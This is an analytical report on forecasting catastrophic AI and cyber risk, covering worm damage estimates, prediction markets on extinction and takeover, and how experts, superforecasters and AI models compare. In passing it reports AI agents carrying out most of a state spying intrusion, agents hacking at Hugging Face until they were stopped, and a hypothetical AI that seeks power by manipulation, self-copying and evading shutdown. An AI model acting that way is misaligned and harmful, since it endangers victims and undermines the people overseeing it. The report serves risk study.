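The rates since 2009 are the better starting point. The older damage estimates are poor, and security has improved: 15 of the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list had appeared by the end of 2008. Of the two rates for $1 billion, 0.25 fits most forecasting questions better, because those questions rarely depend on whether the attacker used a worm.

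As far as anyone knows, AI played no part in WannaCry or NotPetya, so these rates describe the risk before AI could do much to help attackers. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about how AI might change that risk, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round between July 2025 and January 2026. The median expert gave about a 12% chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if AI made no further progress. The median superforecaster gave about 5%, which is close to the historical rate.

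Respondents then imagined that a freely downloadable AI model without safeguards would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an "elite exploit" within three months. An elite exploit, like those the Shadow Brokers leaked, takes over widely used software without any action by the user. The experts' median rose to 41% and the superforecasters' to 15%. Most respondents didn't expect AI to be that capable until around 2030.

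That now looks late. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would meet their condition. They add that the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose tests involved experts with large computing budgets rather than moderately skilled hackers.

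AIRO's weekly cyber forecasts concern cumulative harm on a different scale. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 100,000 deaths or $220 billion as an example of a threshold.

NotPetya caused about a twentieth of the $220 billion in damage needed to reach the threshold. Large worms have done roughly $1 billion of damage a year since 2009, a rate that would take more than two centuries to reach it. However, the experts in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected worms to do about $67 billion of damage a year if AI could write elite exploits, and at that rate the total would reach the threshold in just over three years. Past attacks are therefore of little use for forecasting at this level. The forecast depends almost entirely on how much more dangerous AI makes attackers and on whether fraud counts as a cyber incident, since individuals already lose about $200 billion a year to cybercrime.

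### When is an attack AI's work?

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out a spying campaign. The AI system found ways into the targets' networks, broke in and copied data, doing about 80% to 90% of the work by itself, according to the background section of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). Of the attacks in this section, this is the best candidate for one carried out by AI itself. But it probably added nothing to the FBI's total, and nobody has shown that it caused $1 billion in damage.

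The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. Suppose a spy spends an hour choosing a target and approving the break-in, and an AI agent spends nine hours on everything else. The agent does 90% of the work by time, but the spy makes the decisions that turn that work into an attack. AI might also fail a "but for" test of causation, because the attack might have happened without it. Chinese state-sponsored hackers known as Salt Typhoon compromised at least nine large telecommunications companies in 2024, so such groups can succeed without handing most of the work to AI. AI may have made the later campaign cheaper or faster without being necessary for it.

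A question that requires proof of AI's role will also miss some attacks, because a command from an AI agent can look exactly like one that a person typed. Anthropic could see what its model had done because the group used it through Anthropic's service. The victims could at best see unfamiliar connections and missing data. If the group had run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, perhaps nobody would have found out what the model did. Such questions will miss more attacks if attackers switch to models that no company monitors.

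Loose use of the term has the opposite effect. In a survey from October 2025, half of the respondents at organisations that run critical infrastructure said they had faced an "AI-powered" attack in the previous year. Few of them can have meant anything like the campaign Anthropic disclosed a month later, and some may have counted an email that a chatbot helped to write.

The RAND question shows that an AI clause can matter little. It was on RAND's public forecasting site, which has since closed, and covered attacks before 1 July 2026. Any substantial use of AI satisfied this clause, including AI-written phishing emails, and so did credible news reports that called the attack "AI-powered". The other conditions were much stricter. A government, security company or similar body had to attribute the attack to a state, and the attack had to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country, for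 instance by causing a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million.

Anthropic's case would not have counted because the hackers only spied. If a criminal gang had used AI to shut down every hospital in France for a week, that would not have counted either, because the gang had no ties to a state.

The question resolved no. The final forecast was 4%, from 67 forecasters, but it was made just before the deadline, when there was almost no time left for an attack, so it is not an estimate of the chance of such an attack over the whole half-year the question covered. Some forecasters may have thought an attack had already happened and that investigators would still attribute it. Others may not have returned to lower their estimates.

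The Metaculus question on an infrastructure disaster before 2025 also resolved no. It required that AI play a role and that the damage meet a $1 billion threshold. The table compares it with the other forecasts.

| Forecast | What it measures | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, cybercrime | Losses reported to the FBI in a year | $46 billion (slow progress) or $70 billion (rapid progress) in 2031 | May–June 2026 |
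| Halstead and Righetti's survey | One worm with at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 | 12% (experts), 5% (superforecasters), without further AI progress | July 2025–January 2026 |
| AIRO, cyber risk | Cumulative harm from cyber incidents | Changes weekly | Since September 2026 |
| Metaculus, infrastructure disaster | One attack with over $1 billion of damage that people widely attribute to AI | 1% | Resolved no in January 2025 |
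| RAND Forecasting Initiative | A disruptive attack by a state with substantial use of AI | 4% at closing | Resolved no in July 2026 |

Someone who wants to forecast AI's role could use narrower indicators. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for AI-generated code in malware samples, following what criminals say about AI tools on their forums, and tracking hiring by fraud operations. For example, if AI can run romance scams, the compounds where thousands of people now write the messages should need fewer workers, and that could become visible well before anyone can find AI's effect in the FBI's total. These indicators have gaps, since criminals can disguise code and move to private forums, but they are more closely tied to AI than the FBI's total, which could double again because of cryptocurrency.

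## Can a forecast about extinction or takeover be scored or paid out?

The RAND and Metaculus questions about cyberattacks have resolved, so their forecasters could find out how well they did. Forecasters on a question about human extinction can find out only if humanity survives. Forecasting sites still carry many such questions, and people have tried several ways to make the forecasts useful.

### Nobody collects on a correct "yes"

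Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone before 2030, and she cares only about her own winnings. If Yes costs 30 cents and No costs 70, she has reason to buy No, though at those prices she would have no reason to buy either on any other subject. If humanity survives, she gains 30 cents, and if it doesn't, the 70 cents would have been useless to her anyway. The same reasoning works if No costs 80 or 95 cents, even if she thinks the danger is 90%.

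Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to a manager asking his employees for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If he pays them for accuracy at the end of the quarter, they do best to answer zero, because a bankrupt firm won't pay them.

Bets on a takeover are easier to settle if people survive it, but the exchange has to survive too, which narrows the outcomes the price covers. Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% in March 2025, with seven traders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI will probably cause human extinction, commented that an AI system that killed so many people would in most cases kill everyone. A trader who wants to be paid should therefore bet only on the rarer case in which half a billion people die "without disrupting Manifold settlement".

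### Waiting costs money

If this were the only problem, selfish traders would push every extinction price to almost zero. They don't, partly because buying No ties up money until the deadline. The most a trader should pay for a certain dollar is

price = 1 / (1 + interest rate)^years

At 5% interest, a dollar in five years is worth 1 / 1.05⁵, or about 78 cents today. Someone who is sure that humanity will survive therefore won't pay more than 78 cents for No, so Yes can stay at any price up to 22% without anyone correcting it. Scrooge McDuck, the pseudonymous creator of Manifold's series on AI death tolls, says extinction markets are unattractive even to buyers of No, partly because they can earn more elsewhere.

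The range widens quickly with later deadlines. For a market that ends in 75 years, a dollar certain to be paid at the end is worth less than 3 cents today, so a Yes price of 97% could go uncorrected. In early 2025, Manifold's markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. Probably hardly anyone thought it worth locking up mana to correct these prices, which taken literally imply almost no danger in the 90 years after 2060.

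Discounting can also produce a trend in the price. With one year left, the highest Yes price that traders would leave uncorrected is about 5%, so the price could fall from 22% to 5% over four years even if nobody changed their mind.

### Thin markets

The Manifold series gave 10,000 deaths from an AI disaster a higher chance (56%) than 1,000 deaths (55%), even though any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. A trader could have made a risk-free profit by buying Yes on 1,000 deaths for 55 cents and No on 10,000 deaths for 44 cents. The two bets would have cost 99 cents together, and at least one of them must pay a dollar.

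But the guaranteed profit was one cent after almost four years. At 5% interest, a savings account would have earned about twenty times as much. Each of the two markets also had fewer than 15 traders, so not many people were likely to notice the contradiction.

In a thin market, small bets can move the price. In May 2023, Manifold had a market on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders had pushed the price down to 10% when a user who suspected a statement was coming began to buy Yes. His bets of around 300 mana, worth about $3, made the price jump until other traders pushed it back down. The statement came out on 30 May. People who knew about it had agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying at a low price. Nobody could have told from the price alone that some of the buyers knew the answer.

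### Paying the pessimist first

The simplest way to settle a bet on extinction is to pay the person who expects it upfront, while they can still spend the money. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

The bet reveals little about what either man believed. Caplan (2017) points out that $100 would grow to $200 by 2030 at a real interest rate of 5.5%, so he saw it mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below that. If he could otherwise have earned 2%, his $100 would have become $129, and the bet would favour him unless he thought the chance of doom was above about 35%. Commenters called it a loan, and one thought the main risk was that somebody would forget to settle it. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view of his.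 He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's record to benefit humanity.

Under the terms, Caplan, the sceptic, also wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even after a takeover that spared people.

### Markets that void themselves

Yudkowsky's other repair removes the final payout. His Manifold market is about whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but it becomes void in 2027 and everyone gets their mana back. Until then, gains and losses count towards each trader's wealth. Someone who buys Yes at 13% and sells at 20% has made a profit without waiting for the end of the world. (Voiding may later take that profit back, as a trader on another market complained, in which case the reward is only the use of the mana in the meantime.)

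In early 2025 this market stood at 13%, while a similar one without the voiding rule stood at 5%. The gap might reflect how much the missing payout lowers ordinary prices, or it might equally reflect that people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his market. Both prices are below 22%, so neither had to be corrected even if it was wrong.

The voiding market measures what traders expect other traders to think before 2027. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. In an ordinary market, the price has to match the outcome once the question resolves. This market refunds its traders instead, so if everybody expects the price to stay at 13%, it can stay there whether the real danger is 1% or 50%.

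A different design pays out only if humanity survives. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* becomes void after extinction, so everyone it pays can spend the winnings. In September 2025, with 28 traders, it gave 33% to a slowdown in AI progress, 27% to a benign superintelligence, 17% to an international moratorium and 23% to other reasons. These percentages don't estimate whether humanity will survive. They also don't separate takeover from a good outcome, because the creator will count any superintelligence as benign if humanity survives, even if it has killed many people.

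### Smaller disasters

Scrooge McDuck chose death tolls well below extinction so that winners could collect, and hoped the prices would trace a curve. In many kinds of disaster, such as epidemics and wars, the chance of an event shrinks by a similar factor each time its size grows tenfold. If AI had a 50% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 25% chance of killing 10,000, halving the chance with each further tenfold increase would give about 0.4% for 8 billion.

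Some people expect no such curve for AI and think the world could go from a few deaths in self-driving cars to everyone dying at once. Scrooge McDuck finds their arguments too weak to justify moving that far from the usual pattern. But his markets can't settle the disagreement, since their prices showed no downward slope.

### Rewarding agreement

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, so nobody has to wait for the event. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good track records into two teams and paying each person according to how close they come to the other team's median. The hope is that someone who expects the other team to research the question carefully will do best by doing the same.

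Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on a lazy answer. If three forecasters win a prize only by giving the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century, they could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if at least one forecaster always works hard, the others know this, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same number. People who have argued about AI for years and still disagree don't obviously meet the last condition.

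In the main test, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts a few weeks ahead, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel-matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group, on a scale where lower is better and zero is the lottery group's average. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did somewhat better than the panel-matching group.

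This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder on short-range questions. But Lehmann notes that participants may have trusted the superforecasters to be more accurate than they were, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest than two equally skilled teams would have. Nobody has a track record on extinction that would justify such trust.

Lehmann also doubts that experts will reveal what only they know. Someone who is paid for choosing the same label for a picture as a stranger should say "lynx", even if they recognise an Iberian lynx. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of coming across an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This answer works for articles, but much less well for an unusual argument that AI is very dangerous (or harmless), because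 the other team can know the argument and reject it.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts, for its long-range questions. Its superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction through AI by 2100, while the fifth of them who scored best on this measure gave 0.088%. That group may have been better forecasters, but people who hold the majority view also find it easier to guess what the majority thinks. The organisers can partly test this now that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential*. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that so many lives are at stake that the method would be worth using even if it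 improved planning only one to five years ahead.

### Questions that would change people's minds

Forecasters can also bet on nearer events whose outcome would change their long-range estimates. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding such events. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named possible earlier events that would substantially change that estimate, and said what their new estimate would be. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

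One question resolves yes if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has sought power. Examples include manipulating people, copying itself and hacking. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction 2% and this event 20%. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 6%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 1%. The two cases average out to her current 2%, as they should:

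0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%

The value of information is the amount by which she expects the answer to change her estimate. There are several formulas for it, and the simplest averages the two changes:

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 percentage points

A much more shocking event could have almost no value if she thought it nearly impossible.

The study also reports what share of the uncertainty about extinction would be removed by learning the answer to each question. For our forecaster, we can measure this with the Brier score. Her expected score on the extinction question is 0.0196 now and would be 0.0192 once she knew the answer about the power-seeking system, an improvement of only 2%, even though one of the possible answers would triple her estimate. The eight superforecasters averaged 1.6% for this question. The highest average was 6.3%, for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths without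 an effective response.

Popular AI questions on forecasting sites did far worse, reaching at most 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. But this comparison rests on eight people who were relatively sceptical about AI risk and spent no more than a minute on each question. It also measures how much they expected to change their minds, and they might react differently to the actual events. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to what the power-seeking question describes, since the agents were hacking and OpenAI had to stop them. Even if stopping them cost less than $5 million, it would be useful to know whether the eight have changed their estimates.

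The nearer questions can also have the problems described earlier. The one on administrative disempowerment, which a botched electoral roll could resolve, had the second-highest value of those the study compared, at 3.6%, but hardly anyone traded on Manifold's version. Such questions are also expensive to produce. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tests a cheaper method, in which AI models predict how a group of superforecasters would disagree and then name the factual questions that divide them. Accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to distant events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking that accuracy but calls extending it to distant events an open problem.

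### Are these markets only polls?

In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov advertised several such markets he had created on Manifold and admitted that many weren't liquid. A commenter replied that they were in effect "mana-weighted polls", in which people with more mana have more votes. Scrooge McDuck also thinks extinction markets trade like opinion polls.

Defenders of the markets answer that a poll can still show change. If countries signed a treaty on AI and the market price of an extinction contract then fell, that would be some evidence that the treaty helps. This seems right for sharp moves that follow an event and appear on several sites at once. Slow or isolated changes are much weaker evidence, because a few new traders, a $3 bet or an approaching deadline can also cause them.

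### Metaculus, surveys and AI forecasters

Forecasters on Metaculus don't bet money, so they have none tied up while a question is open and can't gain influence by spending more. But points, like money, are useless after extinction, so someone who wanted only to maximise their points would enter the minimum of 0.1%. If humanity survives, any higher forecast scores worse. It is unknown how many forecasters do this.

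Metaculus' forecasts can also be inconsistent with each other, even though forecasters stake nothing on them, as those on extinction and on a population below 5,000 showed. A Manifold market's creator, commenting on the market, multiplied five Metaculus forecasts that fitted together only roughly and got a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade. At the time, Metaculus gave a 1.4% chance for the whole period to 2100.

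Other scoring rules can push forecasts up. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) criticises a rule that multiplies a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's lifetime in which they took part. Suppose a question runs for 100 days but closes early if the event happens. A forecaster who takes part only in the first ten days gets full weight if the event happens on day ten, but a tenth of that if it never happens. If she thought the event had a 10% chance of happening in those ten days and no chance afterwards, she would get the best expected score by forecasting 53%. Many questions about AI incidents also close early if the event happens.

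Surveys that pay respondents a fixed fee or nothing avoid the problems of payouts and waiting, but they don't reward anyone for thinking harder. The lack of a reward doesn't make people dishonest. Lehmann describes an experiment in which participants who earned money for matching each other's reports soon learned to coordinate on false ones, while those paid a fixed fee were more truthful. But reporting the truth took no effort in that game, and a careful forecast about AI takes days.

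AI forecasters have no winnings to lose, and those in AIRO can't earn a better return elsewhere. Developers can train such systems by rewarding accurate forecasts on questions with known answers, but extinction questions have no such answers. AIRO's models can also find human forecasts when they search the web, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that either is right.

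## Why do experts, superforecasters and AI models give different probabilities?

Surveys and AI ensembles avoid most of the distortions of betting markets, yet their results still differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked several groups nearly the same question: how likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population? For the period to 2100, superforecasters gave 2.13% in 2022, and AI experts gave 12%. In spring 2026, the experts on LEAP's panel gave 5%, and that September the AI models in AIRO gave 12.3%.

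Two people who agree about how dangerous a very capable AI system would be can still give different probabilities, because they read the question differently or disagree about when anyone will build such a system. A group's median also depends on whom the organisers invited. Several studies happen to hold some of these factors constant, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each one matters.

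### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, epidemics and other dangers. Both groups answered the same questions. Participants first forecast alone and then argued in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. The first two rows of the table show the two groups' medians, and the third divides the second row by the first.

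| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction, if AI causes a catastrophe | 25% | 18% | 1.4 |

Dividing medians gives only a rough estimate, but the groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether anyone would survive one.

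Part of the gap comes from how much progress each group expected. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI systems would be able to replace all human labour, or would transform the world about as much. If AI can cause extinction only after it reaches that stage, dividing their 0.38% extinction forecast by 13% gives a 2.9% chance of extinction once such AI exists. An expert who was certain that such AI would arrive and gave extinction a 3% chance would see almost the same danger in it.

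That calculation overstates the agreement, because superforecasters would surely have given such AI a higher probability by 2100 than by 2070. If they had said 30% by 2100, the chance of extinction given such AI would be 1.3%. Even so, different expectations about AI progress could explain much of what looks like a disagreement about danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability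 of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The experts did better on these four questions, but this is weaker evidence of their skill than four independent results would be, because the same surge in language models decided all four. An expert could also predict progress correctly, such as the gold medal, and still be wrong that systems of that kind will kill people.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether people worried about AI and sceptics disagreed merely because they had not listened to each other. It had 22 people, half from each side, read each other's arguments and debate for eight weeks. All the worried participants were experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group ended with a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe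 caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%.

They had started at 25% and 0.10%, so the gap narrowed very little over two months of work, from a factor of 250 to a factor of 167.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would raise their estimates if evaluators found this, and the worried group would lower theirs if evaluators had not found it by 2030. But the participants expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups.

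Many of the sceptics, like the worried group, expected AI to become extremely capable this century, so slow progress can't explain a gap this large. But the sceptics doubted that capable systems would soon take over decisions from people. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly societies usually change and how hard it would be to kill everyone, and they wanted strong evidence before giving up those assumptions. The worried participants thought such history was a poor guide to the arrival of something more intelligent than people.

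The two groups' estimates were much closer for a wider range of harms over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over that period, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, nearly twenty times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. So "sceptical" describes their view of extinction or collapse this century and doesn't imply that they thought AI would turn out well.

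### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

LEAP makes it possible to compare the same forecasters' probabilities under different assumptions about AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly surveys, including academic computer scientists, AI company employees, economists and policy institute staff. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe if AI is still only an assistant in 2030 (slow progress), and if it at least matches the best humans by then (rapid progress). The institute also reported medians without either assumption. The last row of the table gives the forecasts of AIRO's models for comparison.

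| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The middle row should be a weighted average of the scenarios, and it roughly is. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth. (The institute first published this as a 23% probability of the scenario, and changed the wording after readers pointed out that the panel had answered a different question.) If we treat it as a probability anyway, then

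2% = 0.23 × 5% + 0.77 × 1.1%

so the experts must have given about 1.1% by 2050 if progress isn't rapid, close to the 1% they gave for slow progress.

If two people accept the panel's view of the danger but are certain of opposite scenarios for AI progress, their probabilities would therefore differ by a factor of five for both 2050 and 2100. That is nearly as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters on catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, but far too small to explain the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. The full effect of beliefs about progress is probably larger than a factor of five, because the scenarios only run to 2030 and someone who expects slow progress until then may expect a great deal afterwards.

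In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

Forecasts also depend on who is on the panel. LEAP's experts gave 5% by 2100, while the tournament's AI experts had given 12% four years earlier. Over those four years, AI advanced faster than almost anyone in the tournament expected, so we would expect the same people to have raised their estimate. A likely reason for the drop is that the tournament recruited many experts who already worked on existential risk, while LEAP's panel draws on a broader range of professions. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective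 altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading danger to humanity, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

The labels "expert" and "superforecaster" are poor predictors of how worried someone is. Experts are usually the more pessimistic group, but on LEAP's harm event, a kind of disaster with many precedents, superforecasters were more pessimistic (70% against 62%).

### How AIRO arrives at its figures

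The institute uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many AI benchmarks, to choose AIRO's forecasters. It takes the four highest-scoring eligible models, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026 these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Four models from two companies have much more in common than four people from different professions, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a forecast is right.

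Each model researches the web independently every week and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, lists its main sources with its probabilities. It forecasts each event for several periods, from the next six months to the year 2100. One series covers catastrophes from any cause, and another covers those with AI as the proximate cause. A separate series covers AI-enabled human disempowerment, which is the relevant one for readers worried about a takeover without mass death.

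The published figure is the median of four equally weighted forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 6% on 10 September, with Opus 5 lowest at 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra highest at 7.5%. The middle two forecasts must average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5's forecast was at most a third of the next lowest. The median would still have been 6% if Opus 5's forecast had been zero.

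AIRO's most recent published figure for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is lower. Harford gave it as under 5% on 23 September, while the figure for catastrophes from any cause was still 8.5%. Nobody has explained the change, but the median would fall below 5% if just one model in the middle lowered its forecast by slightly more than two percentage points.

AIRO also links risk to the speed of AI progress. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI system will have on Epoch's index six months later. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the catastrophe again, assuming the score will be as high as its own 75th percentile, the level it gives a 25% chance of being exceeded. This assumption raised the forecasts for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would turn 0.47% into about 0.67%.

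If AI does unusually well on benchmarks by next March, companies will probably also have spent more and competed harder, and either could raise the risk by itself. Better benchmark scores therefore may not be the cause of the 42% increase in risk.

AIRO's models gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, while LEAP's experts gave 4.2%. Almost all of this difference comes from their estimates for AI. Subtracting those estimates leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, which covers nuclear war, epidemics and other dangers.

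Expected progress, at least as LEAP defines it, can't explain that difference, because the models' 6% by 2050 is higher than the experts' forecast even for a world in which rapid progress is certain. The wording should, if anything, lower the models' forecast, since AIRO's question requires AI to be the proximate cause. The timing may have mattered, because the models made their forecasts after OpenAI, Anthropic and others had disclosed the break-ins by their agents, while the experts made theirs before.

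### What the models have read

AI models may also partly repeat what people have published. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models, which could not search the web, a question from a survey of AI researchers. It asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. The models' median answer was 10%, against 5% for the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question.

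The models agreed with each other much more than the researchers did. The middle 90% of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers gave between 0% and 70%. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models' answers probably reflect an average of human writing, adjusted by the companies' training, rather than independent judgments.

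More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. This fits less well with mere copying. Better models may understand the danger better, or they may have absorbed more of the writing by people who worry about it. We can't tell which from the data.

When Kauk put the question to the same model several times, the answers varied, and chance differences like these made up nearly half of the variation among single answers. AIRO's models do more research than the models in Kauk's study did and may be steadier, but a move in AIRO's median from 6% to just under 5% could still be noise. A new model in the ensemble could also shift the median without any change in the world.

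### Does accuracy on short questions carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute's main argument for taking AIRO seriously is that AI systems have become good forecasters. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, combines questions that software generates from data series such as share prices with questions from forecasting sites such as Manifold and Metaculus. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from forecasting sites, a system by the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

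Critics doubt even this, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on later questions. Those estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the comparison a race that superforecasters left two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute lists the same problem as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

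The questions from forecasting sites have another problem, which is that entrants receive the current market price with each question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 forecasters in August and found that 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price. None reliably did better than copying, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. This matters for AIRO because no sensible market price exists for a catastrophe in 2050. The nearest substitute is what other people have published, which Kauk suspects the models of averaging.

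Results on Metaculus changed quickly. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters beat a team of bots in every quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, with a lead of 11 points at the beginning and 20 at the end. By early September 2026, two AI systems held the top places in the Metaculus Cup, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports. The blog Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, calls such tournaments "exhibition results" rather than strict comparisons. He attributes the systems' success mainly to how much work they can do, since half an hour is enough for them to do research that would take him a week.

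AI systems are now very good at short-range forecasting, but the winners are mostly specialised systems. AIRO uses general models, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated in November 2026 were about six months behind the specialised ones.

For AIRO, the larger doubt is whether skill at predicting next month's share prices or elections helps with events that are rare and decades away. A benchmark based on the Brier score can hardly detect errors about rare events. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says q, the forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by

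(q − p)²

Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 70% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, while forecasting 5% when it is 0.5% worsens it by only 0.002, even though the second forecast overstates the risk tenfold. ForecastBench's main score is a rescaled Brier score, so a model could overstate or understate every rare risk by a factor of ten and still rank near the top.

The accuracy of long-range forecasts is also hard to measure. In March 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that the benchmark's resolved questions were mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers human forecasters, not AI models. We cannot yet tell which models gave good forecasts in 2026 about what would happen by 2050.

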